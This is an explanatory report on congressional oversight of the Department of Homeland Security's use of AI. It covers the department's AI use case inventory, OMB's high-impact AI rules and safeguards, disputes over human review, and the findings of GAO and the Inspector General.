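# The House Homeland Security Committee and the Department of Homeland Security's own use of AI

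## The committee, the department and the rules for listing AI

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the US cabinet department responsible for border security, immigration enforcement, airport screening, disaster response and the protection of civilian government networks. Congress created it in 2002 out of 22 existing agencies and offices, and its constituent agencies, known as components, still do much of its work. Since 2022 the department has published a list of its uses of artificial intelligence (AI), called an AI use case inventory. Each use case is one application of AI, such as matching a traveller's face to a passport photo. The House Committee on Homeland Security is one of several bodies that can ask whether the list is accurate and whether the department uses the listed systems safely.

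Most of what follows concerns five of the department's components. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests, detains and deports people, mostly away from the border. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) polices the border and the ports of entry. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for immigration benefits, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air passengers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) works with other agencies and private operators to protect critical infrastructure. ICE's use of AI has grown fastest lately. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted more than 200 active uses across the department in January 2026, nearly 37% more than in July 2025, with 25 new ones at ICE.

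### What the committee can do, and who runs it

The House set the committee up in 2002 and made it permanent in 2005. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Committee on Homeland Security* page, its remit covers overall homeland security policy and the "organization, administration, and general management" of DHS. It also covers particular DHS functions, including transportation security, cybersecurity, research, and border and port security. Its authority over border security excludes immigration policy and enforcement away from the border, which belong to the House Judiciary Committee. Whether DHS keeps an honest inventory of its AI is a question of general management, but a bill restricting ICE's use of face recognition in a city far from any border would go at least partly to Judiciary.

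The chair holds most of the committee's formal power. Under the *Rules of the Committee on Homeland Security for the 119th Congress* (2025), the chair decides what business the committee takes up, and subcommittee chairs need the committee chair's approval to set a hearing date. The committee has delegated its subpoena power to the chair, who must notify the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) before issuing a subpoena. The chair should consult the ranking member 24 hours ahead where practicable, but does not need their consent.

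The minority has some powers of its own. The ranking member questions witnesses immediately after the chair, hires separate staff and runs a separate website. Minority members can submit written questions after a hearing, and if most of them ask, they can call their own witnesses for at least one day. They can introduce bills, though the chair controls which bills the committee considers and a majority must vote to send one to the full House. Any member can write to the department, but DHS has no legal duty to answer these letters, and a ranking member, unlike a chair, cannot follow up with a subpoena. The minority's best option is probably a request to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, because GAO gives requests from ranking members the same standing as requests from chairs.

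Republicans have held the majority since January 2023. Mark Green of Tennessee chaired the committee until he left Congress on 20 July 2025 (Ballotpedia, *United States House of Representatives Committee on Homeland Security*), and Andrew Garbarino of New York succeeded him. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi was chair from 2019 to 2023 and has been ranking member since. Democrats on the committee therefore could not compel DHS to answer their letters throughout the period when it hired its AI specialists and then changed its AI rules under a new president.

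That will change in January 2027, because Democrats won both chambers in the election of 3 November 2026. Within hours, the committee's Democrats posted a message to Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin: "clear your calendar" (Wriston, Barragán and Chapin, 2026, *A new congress puts Homeland Security on notice*). Thompson said House Democrats would investigate how the administration has used the department (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats' midterm sweep puts CISA cuts, intelligence disputes under scrutiny*). The planned oversight ranges from ICE's rapid expansion to staffing cuts at CISA (Federal News Network, 2026, *DHS to face aggressive investigations, oversight in next Congress*).

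### Other bodies with a claim on the subject

News reports often credit a letter or report on DHS's AI to "House Democrats" or "the Homeland Security committee", which can mislead readers about which body was responsible. The House Oversight Committee has authority over management across the government, including procurement and public records, so bills on how agencies in general should govern AI tend to go there, as the *Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act* did. The committee can also investigate DHS directly. The committee's senior Democrat, Robert Garcia, called himself the incoming chairman in a statement on election night.

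In the Senate, a single body, the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, both oversees DHS and writes laws on government-wide management. It therefore handled the PREPARED for AI Act (2024), on how agencies buy and use AI, and reported the bill in December 2024. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, chaired the committee until January 2025, when Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, took over. The minority can have more power there than on the House committee. In one of its subcommittees, under rules printed in the Congressional Record (2025), a ranking member who objects to a subpoena can force the members to vote on it.

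Audits by GAO and the DHS Inspector General take longer than a letter but usually get further into the department's files. Both offices can recommend changes but not order them. GAO, which is part of the legislative branch, often works at a committee's request but can also start an audit itself. It conducted *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of the department's use of AI for cybersecurity, on the authority of its own head, the Comptroller General. The audit found that DHS had wrongly labelled one of the two cybersecurity entries in its 2022 inventory as AI. GAO addressed the report to Senators Peters and Paul. The Inspector General is part of DHS but works independently of its management and reports to both the secretary and Congress.

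### How the inventory became a legal duty

President Trump established the inventory in his first term through *Executive Order 13960*, signed on 3 December 2020. Each agency must prepare a yearly inventory of its "non-classified and non-sensitive" AI use cases, both current and planned, and publish it to the extent practicable, with allowance for sensitive law enforcement information. Agencies must also review their inventories and fix or retire any AI that breaks the order's principles, which include lawfulness, accuracy and regular monitoring.

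Trump's order exempted the Defense Department and agency components wholly within the intelligence community. For other agencies, it exempted AI in national security systems, AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, and AI research and development. DHS has two intelligence community members, the Office of Intelligence and Analysis and the Coast Guard's intelligence arm, so even a perfect DHS inventory would not cover all of the department's AI. The order gives the public no rights enforceable in court. DHS published its first inventory under the order in 2022, with 21 use cases.

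The *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act*, enacted on 23 December 2022, put the duty into statute. Under section 7225, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets AI rules for federal agencies, must require agencies to maintain AI inventories and make them public. The requirement had to begin within 60 days of enactment and run for five years, so as enacted it lapses around February 2028. Without the statute, the inventories would depend on OMB's own memos and on the executive order, which has no end date but can be revoked by a president at will.

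In the Act, Congress also set requirements specifically for DHS. It gave the secretary 180 days to issue policies on buying and using AI, with "full consideration" of privacy and civil liberties, and gave the Inspector General the same time to identify the training auditors would need to examine AI. The Act also requires OMB to brief three committees, House Homeland Security, House Oversight and the Senate committee, on AI contracting and a set of pilot projects. No one has to deliver an inventory to these committees or explain one to them, so their members read it on the department's public website.

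President Biden added safeguards to what had been mostly a disclosure exercise. His *Executive Order 14110*, issued on 30 October 2023, led to OMB memo M-24-10 in March 2024. The memo created two categories of AI that needed extra care, rights-impacting and safety-impacting. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices to these uses or stop them, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. Every agency also had to name a Chief AI Officer responsible for its use of AI.

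Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which changed less than its title suggests. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* noted that OMB had kept the Chief AI Officers, the governance boards and the inventories. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, traced both memos to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, academics and industry. OMB merged the two Biden categories into one, "high-impact AI". It also dropped some protections for individuals, including the duty to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and the option, where practicable, to have a human decide instead.

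### What an entry contains

The current inventory format comes from OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Agencies had to send their inventories to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. Across the government, 56 agencies reported 3,611 individual uses, about twice the previous year's 1,757, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

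OMB lets agencies report 20 everyday kinds of AI use collectively instead of giving each use its own entry. These include drafting documents, generating code and unlocking a phone by face. They also include managing security controls on information systems, so some of the department's cybersecurity AI may be reported only collectively. Agencies must still give every high-impact use its own entry.

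Each entry gives the name of the use, the component responsible and the stage of development: pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. It describes the problem the AI is meant to solve, the expected benefits and the system's outputs. It also gives the start date, any vendor, the data behind the model, whether the use involves personal information, and any demographic variables the model uses as inputs. A retired use stays on the list for one more year, after which the department can remove it.

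Entries for deployed high-impact uses have nine more fields on risk management. Most are multiple choice, so a reader can learn that ICE has completed an impact assessment, for example, but not what it found. Only one field, on the AI's potential impacts and how the agency identified them, takes a free-text answer.

Agencies can leave an AI use out of the public version where disclosure would conflict with law or policy, such as the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, they must publish the rest. OMB barred agencies from withholding an entry to hide inefficiency or legal violations, or to avoid embarrassment. But each agency decides for itself what to withhold, and outsiders cannot easily check whether an omission is justified.

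### High-impact AI and the minimum practices

AI is high-impact, in OMB's definition, when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
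- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

A use can fall in the category even with a human in the loop, because the test is how much the decision relies on the AI's output.

OMB also listed 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, and several are part of DHS's daily work. These include biometric identification, social media monitoring and the tracking of private vehicles in public spaces, all for law enforcement. They also include risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter or stay in the country, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision.

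For every high-impact use an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions. An agency without access to a vendor's code or model must find another method, such as querying the system and studying its answers.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering purpose, data quality, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer who took no part in the development must examine it, but that reviewer works for the same agency. A named official then signs to accept the risk.
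3. Monitor the system after deployment for poor performance and for harm to rights.
4. Train the people who operate it, specifically for that system.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Collect feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

The words "where appropriate" and "where practicable" give agencies a lot of discretion, especially on appeals. The deadline was firmer, giving agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. After that, they had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. OMB can demand evidence of compliance, but it set no penalty for missing the deadline.

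### Pilots, determinations and waivers

An agency has three ways to keep an AI use running without meeting all seven practices. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. OMB did not set a numerical limit for scale or duration. People who encounter the AI in a pilot should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable.

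The public also sees less about pilots, because the nine risk fields apply only to deployed systems. DHS had listed ICE's "License Plate Capture and Analysis" tool as operational from September 2025. FedScoop reported in *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) that the department moved the tool back to pilot status in July 2026 and removed its risk management answers, without giving a reason.

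The second way is for an agency to determine that a use on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses is not high-impact. An agency official puts the reasoning in writing and notifies the Chief AI Officer, who must show it to OMB on request and can reopen the question at any time. Agencies usually argue that the AI only supports a decision and is not a principal basis for it. DHS made this argument about the "Consular Consolidated Database", which USCIS officers use with face recognition to look for fraud when screening visa applications. The department describes it as an advanced search tool and says no decision rests principally on its output. That may well be right for a given system, but it is hard to test from outside because it depends on how much weight officers give to what they see on the screen. The memo requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination and the reason for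 it, but OMB's 2025 reporting guidance sets out a procedure for publishing waivers and none for determinations.

A waiver excuses a high-impact use from one or more of the practices without changing its classification. OMB requires the Chief AI Officer to find in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would be an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical work. The officer cannot delegate the decision and must recertify each waiver every year. The agency must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Even if a use is missing from the public inventory, the agency must disclose how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

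## The AI use case inventory: what counts as AI and what counts as high-impact

DHS itself decides whether a system is AI and, if so, whether its use is high-impact. If it gets the first decision wrong, its public inventory will include ordinary software or omit actual AI. Failing to label a high-impact use matters more to the people affected, because officers can then use the system without the safeguards OMB requires.

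### Whether a system is AI

For the first inventory, in 2022, components submitted 79 uses and headquarters published 21. GAO found that the Chief Technology Officer Directorate, the headquarters office that compiles the list, had removed uses that components marked as sensitive and uses that were purely research, as the executive order required. The directorate had compared the components' descriptions with the legal definition of AI but had not checked that the descriptions were right. Officials told GAO that they left that check to the components and to the department's usual reviews of technology purchases, which do not address whether a system is AI. When headquarters asked for corrections, some components did not reply.

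Two of the 21 entries concerned cybersecurity. Both were parts of Automated Indicator Sharing, a CISA service through which companies, agencies and foreign governments exchange warning signs of cyberattacks. One, Automated Scoring and Feedback, checks whether other sources corroborate a submission and attaches a confidence score. The other, Automated PII Detection, flags personally identifiable information (PII), such as names and email addresses, so that an analyst can remove it before CISA shares the submission.

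In July 2023, after a series of interviews and document requests, CISA staff told GAO that the scoring tool was not AI and that they had not developed it as AI. Headquarters officials said they had listed it because it met the executive order's broad definition. The CISA staff also said they did not understand how to get an entry removed, and the tool was still on the public list that November.

The order takes its definition from the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which counts a system as AI if it fits any of five descriptions:

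- It works in varying and unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or it learns from data and improves.
- It solves tasks that need human-like abilities, such as perception, cognition, planning or communication.
- Its designers meant it to think or act like a person.
- It is a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task.
- Its designers meant it to act rationally, pursuing goals through perception, reasoning and decisions.

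Headquarters had the better reading of those words. A human analyst would otherwise have to decide whether other sources support a report and how far to trust it, so the tool arguably fits the second description and perhaps the fourth. CISA based its objection on how engineers had built the tool, which doesn't matter under the second description. But a tax calculator might also qualify on headquarters' reading. GAO accepted CISA's view without testing the tool against the definition. Its audit did clearly establish that two parts of DHS disagreed about an entry and had no working procedure for settling the disagreement.

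OMB's March 2024 memo narrowed the definition by excluding systems that only follow rules written by people. Eric Hysen, then the department's Chief AI Officer, applied that exclusion to an ICE tool called the Risk Classification Assessment, as he explained in *AI at DHS* (2024). The tool assesses whether a person arrested for immigration violations is dangerous or likely to flee, and in some cases recommends whether to detain them. An ICE officer makes the decision and a supervisor reviews it. Because the software applies ICE's existing rules and does not learn from data, Hysen concluded that it was not AI and left it off the inventory.

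Leaving the tool out of the inventory follows OMB's wording, and Hysen noted that the department's other privacy and technology rules still covered it. But a fixed formula can affect a detained person as much as a learned model can, and anyone using the inventory to find the software behind detention decisions would miss this tool.

### What GAO found when it examined one entry closely

GAO then measured Automated PII Detection against 11 practices from its own framework for accountable AI. CISA fully met four by consulting stakeholders, writing technical specifications, checking legal compliance and setting up human supervision. It partly met five others. For instance, it had clear goals but did not measure whether the tool met the goal of sharing threat information quickly. It also tested the tool's performance only after putting the 2018 version into use.

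CISA met neither of the two practices on data. It could not document where the data used to develop the tool came from, because the staff involved had left and the agency kept records for only three years. Officials thought the data might have included invented names, email addresses and Social Security numbers. They considered the data adequate for the purpose but knew of no assessment of its reliability.

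Even the supervision that GAO rated as fully in place had limits. CISA staff had once checked every submission that might contain PII, but there were too many, so the agency changed the tool's rules to show analysts only submissions with more than one type of PII.

GAO made eight recommendations, one on the inventory and seven on the PII tool. DHS agreed with all eight, and GAO later closed them as implemented, based on work the department did between September 2024 and January 2025. For the inventory, DHS issued guidance in October 2024 that made one manager in each component responsible for the accuracy of its entries. That manager must consult people with technical knowledge of the system, and a headquarters official then reviews the submission. For the PII tool, CISA wrote a monitoring plan and testing procedures and set up a dashboard that tracks false detections, among other measures.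 CISA also documented its data sources, but GAO's summary describes these as data sent in by outside partners, which does not replace the lost records of how CISA first developed the tool.

Two entries from the same CISA service are too small a sample to estimate an error rate for the other 19. GAO said only that the mistake "raises questions about the overall reliability" of the inventory. The department provided better evidence when Hysen acknowledged that earlier inventories had included technologies that were not AI and ideas that nobody had implemented. GAO's cybersecurity audit looked only for entries that did not belong on the list, but the DHS Inspector General later found 66 uses missing from the department's reporting, including ICE's face recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

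DHS's inventory also lacked required data. In December 2023, GAO published an audit of AI at 23 civilian agencies. Twenty had reported uses of AI, but only five of those had given complete information about every use. DHS was among the other 15. It also had no plan to fix or retire AI that violated the executive order's principles. DHS agreed to correct the inventory and sent GAO its 2023 version in March 2024, but GAO still found gaps.

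GAO examined the subject again in February 2026 and found the required information in the January 2026 inventory, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The article notes that GAO's finding did not establish whether any system was accurate. A component can complete a field by answering that a safeguard is still in progress.

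### How the list grew, and why the totals differ

News reports give different totals for the same inventory, mostly because some count only active uses and others count every entry. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* noted that the 2024 inventory included systems in development and systems DHS had shut down, as well as active ones. *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, from the think tank New America, appears to have counted all of these for 2024, as Nextgov did for January 2026. Hysen and FedScoop counted only active uses.

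| Version | Number of uses | What the number covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21 | All entries | GAO |
| 2023, as of November | 50 | All entries | GAO |
| 2023, final | 67 | All entries, including some never put into use | Hysen |
| December 2024 | 158 | Active uses | Hysen |
| December 2024 | 198 | All known uses | New America |
| July 2025 revision | About 150 | Active uses, calculated from the reported growth of nearly 37% | FedScoop |
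| January 2026 | 205 | Active uses | FedScoop |
| January 2026 | 238 | All entries | Nextgov |

"Active" includes uses still in development, so officers may not be using every active system. Nextgov described all 238 entries in the January 2026 list as deployed, which cannot be right if 33 of them were not active. The growth in active uses also depends on the starting date, and is about 30% when measured from December 2024 instead of July 2025.

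Some of the growth came from fuller disclosure. In November 2023 DHS added face comparison tools to its list. Ben Winters of the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called it "concerning" that the disclosure was late and incomplete, in EPIC's *Homeland Security adds facial comparison, machine learning uses to AI inventory* (2023). Early in 2024 the department's AI governance board told components to disclose as many uses as possible, and DHS then listed sensitive uses it had previously withheld. The number of data fields rose from 17 to 54. Other changes lowered the count. For example, CISA merged two similar entries on detecting threats in networks.

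Disclosure probably does not explain all of the growth at ICE. The website Immigration Impact counted 23 ICE uses and 59 CBP uses in the 2024 inventory. Nextgov counted 51 for ICE and 83 for CBP in January 2026, although its figures may include inactive entries that the earlier counts left out. Law enforcement was the largest category that month, with 86 entries, 35 of them high-impact.

### Mobile Fortify and the missed deadline

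Of the 205 active uses in January 2026, DHS rated 51 as high-impact. Another 46 fell into categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but officials decided these uses were not. In December 2024, under the Biden administration's similar categories, Hysen had rated 39 uses as affecting rights or safety and exempted 27. Exempted uses rose from about 41% to 47% of the combined total of rated and exempted uses, so the heavy use of exemptions began before the current administration.

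Mobile Fortify, a phone app, drew the most attention of the high-impact tools. Officers use it to capture images of a person's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the images to CBP systems that compare them with government records. ICE and CBP began using the app in May 2025. It first appeared in the public inventory in January 2026, after the news site 404 Media had revealed its use.

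ICE reported in that inventory that it had not finished the app's impact assessment or identified its potential impacts. It was still developing procedures to detect harm to privacy and civil liberties. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, ICE also had no fail-safe, no way for people to contest a match, and unfinished training for officers. ICE had not yet broken OMB's rules, because the April deadline had not passed. But officers had already used the app in immigration operations for eight months, and Democratic lawmakers were seeking to limit its misuse.

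DHS posted its next update in July, though it was dated 12 June. In it, ICE stated that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" for Mobile Fortify. EconoTimes noted that the entry included no monitoring results or accuracy rate. ICE also stated that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, so CBP presumably holds any accuracy figures.

Because of the late update, the public record does not show whether DHS finished the safeguards by 3 April and published them late, or whether officers kept using tools that OMB had told agencies to discontinue. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit group, told FedScoop that people should have "pretty big questions" about those months. DHS did not answer FedScoop's request for comment before publication.

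### What changed in July 2026

The July update filled in most of the missing answers on high-impact uses, but DHS also removed some. CBP had rated its "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" tool as high-impact and completed the risk management fields. In the update, it determined that the tool was not high-impact and erased the answers without giving a reason. CBP may have had a good reason, but outsiders cannot assess it. Tom Bowman of CDT called the tool's listing perhaps "the most troubling entry in the set".

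When ICE returned its licence plate tool to pilot status, it deleted its answers about the tool's safeguards. This removed less information, because every deleted answer had read "in-progress". But the change also excused ICE from finishing those safeguards, if the tool qualified as a limited pilot.

ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés and had been in use only since January. The other, Hurricane Score, dated from February 2019. It gave people ICE was monitoring outside detention a score from one to five for how likely they were to abscond, using factors such as past violations and time in the programme.

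Hurricane Score is one of the few tools for which the public record shows that the safeguards changed how an agency tested it. During the 2024 review, Hysen and his colleagues found that ICE had not tested the scores enough for bias. They worked with ICE to compare the scores with who had absconded, and reported no meaningful difference in accuracy by age, gender or nation of origin. Hysen's post did not include the figures behind that conclusion. DHS did not publicly explain why it retired the tool.

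Other entries improved. TSA reclassified its "Answer Engine" screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked the appeals requirement as not applicable. Bowman objected that the tool could contribute to someone being detained or refused travel. He praised ICE's entry on a translation tool used in immigration interviews. That entry listed the vendor, the risks and the steps to reduce them, and showed that the tool had been running since June 2025, although the previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

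TSA's customer service assistant, "AskTSA", disappeared from the list without explanation. Even a retired use should have stayed listed for a year, so the deletion looks like an error unless DHS now reports the tool together with others.

### The dispute over human review

DHS's usual reason for exempting a use is that a person reviews the AI's output before anyone acts on it. Hysen set out this argument most fully for CBP's Autonomous Surveillance Towers, which monitor the border with cameras and other sensors. Their AI identifies whether an object is a person, and agents review every alert, so Hysen concluded that the AI was not a principal basis for any decision affecting rights. He said he would have decided otherwise if the software predicted whether someone belonged to a smuggling group, or if its alerts automatically dispatched agents. He still told CBP to apply the safeguards by February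 2025 because of public interest in the towers.

Froude (2026) rejected this reasoning in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. Agents cannot watch the whole border, so they depend on the software to select what they look at, and its alerts determine where armed officers go. Froude also claimed, more broadly, that people cannot set aside an AI's output once they have seen it, so it becomes part of the basis for what they do next.

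The narrower argument is strong, because an agent who reviews an alert can catch a false alarm but never sees what the software ignored. The broader argument goes too far, because it would also cover a search engine, which influences whoever reads its results without being a principal basis for what they decide. Froude also overstated the case in writing that DHS has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, since DHS classified Mobile Fortify and Hurricane Score that way.

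Hurricane Score is the hardest case for DHS to reconcile with its own argument. ICE officers reviewed the scores and treated them as one factor among many, yet Hysen still classified the tool as affecting rights because it informed their decisions. Human review was therefore not enough to exempt it. The tool seems to differ from the towers in that it made a prediction about a particular person, and asking whether a tool does this would be a more defensible test than asking whether someone reviews its output.

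Even that test gives an uncomfortable result for ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), a tool from the software company Palantir that ICE uses to find people. Its AI extracts addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records. DHS exempted it because the output is only address data, which officers check before acting. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* objected that the tool helps ICE choose which neighbourhoods to raid. Extracting an address involves no judgement about anyone's character or future conduct, but if the software extracts the wrong one and the officer misses the mistake, ICE may go to the wrong home.

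Data on how often officers reject ELITE's leads would help more than further debate about the word "principal". If officers reject a sizable share of the leads after checking them, the human review is real. If they accept nearly all of them, either the software is very accurate or the check is a formality, and DHS would need to test a sample to find out which. OMB does not require agencies to report these figures in the inventory. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) likewise argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the public cannot judge the risks of particular systems from what DHS publishes. A high-impact label may also guarantee less now, because a revised DHS policy lets the Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*.

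## The Chief AI Officer, the AI Corps and the department's AI strategies

The Chief AI Officer makes the final decision within DHS on which AI uses need safeguards. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas appointed the first, Eric Hysen, on 14 September 2023, six months before OMB told every agency to name such an officer. Hysen also remained the department's Chief Information Officer (CIO).

### One official with two jobs

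As CIO, Hysen ran the department's information technology, including its staff, infrastructure and security. According to his official DHS biography, *Eric Hysen*, his job as Chief AI Officer was to promote "AI innovation and safety". He and Dimitri Kusnezov, the under secretary for science and technology, also led an AI Task Force, which Mayorkas had created in April 2023 to find uses for AI in the department's work.

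Components could easily ignore a Chief AI Officer who had no say over technology budgets or security approvals, so it helps to give the post to the CIO, who has a say over both. But combining the posts creates a conflict of interest, because a CIO is judged largely on delivering systems that a Chief AI Officer sometimes has to delay or stop.

In the department's 2024 review of its AI uses, a senior official in each component first decided, with lawyers and technical experts, whether a use affected rights or safety. At headquarters, the CIO's office, the Privacy Office and the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties then checked that decision, and Hysen made the final one. Some of the advice he received therefore came from his own staff in the CIO's office, and the privacy and civil rights offices were the only headquarters reviewers with no stake in delivering the technology.

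Hysen issued no waivers in that review. Of the 29 deployed uses that he rated as affecting rights or safety, 24 met the required practices by December 2024. The other five needed extensions until December 2025, which only OMB could grant. These five were a CBP translation app, two CBP tools for searching social media, a CBP body scanner, and an ICE tool that picks out faces in video evidence. DHS said it still needed information from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring. The process looks reasonably strict for the uses that Hysen classified as risky, but his 27 exemptions are harder to judge because he did not need OMB's approval for them.

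Hysen openly acknowledged resistance inside the department, saying at a security conference in March 2024 that building public trust in AI often "runs counter to how law enforcement and security agencies generally tend to operate". FedScoop's *AI transparency creates ‘big cultural challenge’ for parts of DHS* reported his view that the department had to consider privacy, civil rights and transparency from the start of a project instead of adding them at the end. The law enforcement and security components also supplied many of the inventory's most sensitive entries, and Hysen depended on them to describe their own tools.

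### Strategies and rules, 2020 to January 2025

DHS adopted its first AI strategy on 3 December 2020, the day Trump signed the order that created the inventory. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020) set five goals: assess the likely effects of AI on homeland security, invest in computing and research, reduce the risks, build a skilled workforce, and improve public trust. In it, DHS admitted that it was running AI systems without a unified approach. The department promised an implementation plan with roles and timelines for each component, a yearly progress report to the secretary, and a review of the strategy in 2024.

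Binding rules followed in August 2023, when Mayorkas issued Policy Statement 139-06, which adopted the principles of Trump's 2020 order. It also barred DHS from letting AI make decisions based on "inappropriate consideration" of characteristics such as race, gender and ethnicity, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS creates new chief of AI and unveils safety policies* (2023). A separate directive required the department to test every face recognition system against national and international standards, and barred officers from taking enforcement action on the basis of a match alone. It also let US citizens opt out in certain settings outside law enforcement.

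In March 2024 DHS published a roadmap that Mayorkas and Hysen called the "most detailed AI plan" any federal agency had produced (Washington Technology's *DHS unveils new AI roadmap*, 2024). It covered the department's own use of AI, the safety of AI in critical infrastructure, and partnerships with companies and researchers. Its firmest commitments were three pilots of generative AI. Homeland Security Investigations, the part of ICE that investigates smuggling and other crimes, would use a language model to search its investigative reports, partly to find fentanyl networks (Defense Daily's *DHS Plans AI Pilot Projects In Three Mission Areas*). The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would use generative AI to help local governments plan for disasters, and USCIS would use it to train immigration officers. In October 2024 DHS announced that, by its own assessment, all three pilots had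 succeeded.

Directive 139-08 replaced the 2023 policy statement in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Randolph Alles, the under secretary for management, signed it. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* listed the things it forbade DHS staff to do:

- rely on AI output as the sole basis for an enforcement action or for denying government benefits
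- use AI in decisions that involve "unlawful or improper" consideration of traits such as race, religion, disability or emotional state, or of predictions of future behaviour
- profile, target or discriminate against people improperly on those grounds
- carry out unlawful or improper large-scale surveillance or tracking of individuals
- share data or AI output with outsiders who would use it in breach of law or policy
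- use AI in any other way that breaks the law or government policy

Most of these bans depend on the words "unlawful" and "improper". Unlawful conduct was already forbidden, and the list does not define "improper". The ban on relying solely on AI is clearer, but an officer can satisfy it by adding almost any other reason. It is also much narrower than OMB's "principal basis" test for high-impact AI. ICE could treat a face match as the main reason to detain someone without breaking the directive, as long as it was not the only reason.

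### What the Inspector General found

The DHS Inspector General released an audit of the department's AI governance on 30 January 2025, ten days after Trump returned to office. It examined how far DHS had developed and implemented policies for its use of AI. Executive Gov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use* reported that the auditors credited DHS with issuing guidance, appointing a Chief AI Officer and setting up a task force and working groups, but judged these steps insufficient.

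The inspector general's most damaging finding was that DHS had never written the implementation plan it promised for its 2020 strategy, and so "did not effectively execute the strategy", as quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The department therefore had goals for four years without anyone clearly responsible for meeting them. The roadmap and the Biden-era rules filled some of the gap, but they came from separate initiatives.

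The auditors also found weaknesses in the two offices meant to act as a check on the CIO's side of the department. The Privacy Office had no formal process for deciding which programmes to review or confirming that reviews were finished. When it checked in 2024, it found several incomplete reviews, including some of generative AI tools. The civil rights office had drafted but not finished a framework for assessing AI risks, and it had no formal process for continuing oversight. The Inspector General blamed a shortage of resources in both offices.

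This finding complicates Hysen's account of the 2024 review. Both offices took part, and he said they helped confirm that individual tools met the rules. But a one-time review before a deadline is easier to staff than the continuous monitoring needed to catch a tool that grows less accurate or that officers begin to use for a new purpose.

The audit also found that DHS and its components had no formal process for checking the data in their AI reports, which matches what GAO had found in the cybersecurity entries. According to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*, the auditors also found that the department relied on vendors' assessments of their own products when it approved commercial generative AI tools for staff, and did little validation itself.

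The Inspector General made 20 recommendations, and DHS agreed with all of them. They included updating the AI strategy, writing a department-wide risk management framework, tracking privacy reviews properly, and finishing the civil rights framework and providing enough staff to use it. The department reported later in 2025 that it had created a risk management framework. The recommendations for the civil rights office made less progress under the new administration.

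### The rise and fall of the AI Corps

DHS also needed people who could build and assess AI systems. At a recruiting event in Mountain View, California, on 6 February 2024, Mayorkas and Hysen launched a campaign to hire 50 of them for a new AI Corps. Axios' *Homeland Security seeks AI talent from Silicon Valley* noted that House Republicans tried and failed to impeach Mayorkas the same day. Recruits asked about remote work more than almost anything else, and officials said they were very open to it.

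The department placed the Corps in the CIO's office and modelled it on the US Digital Service, a White House team that brought technologists into government for specific projects. To recruit quickly, the department used flexible hiring authorities that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had announced for AI jobs in late 2023 (Alder, in *DHS seeks 50 artificial intelligence experts for new AI Corps*). More than 14,000 people applied, many of them from large technology companies.

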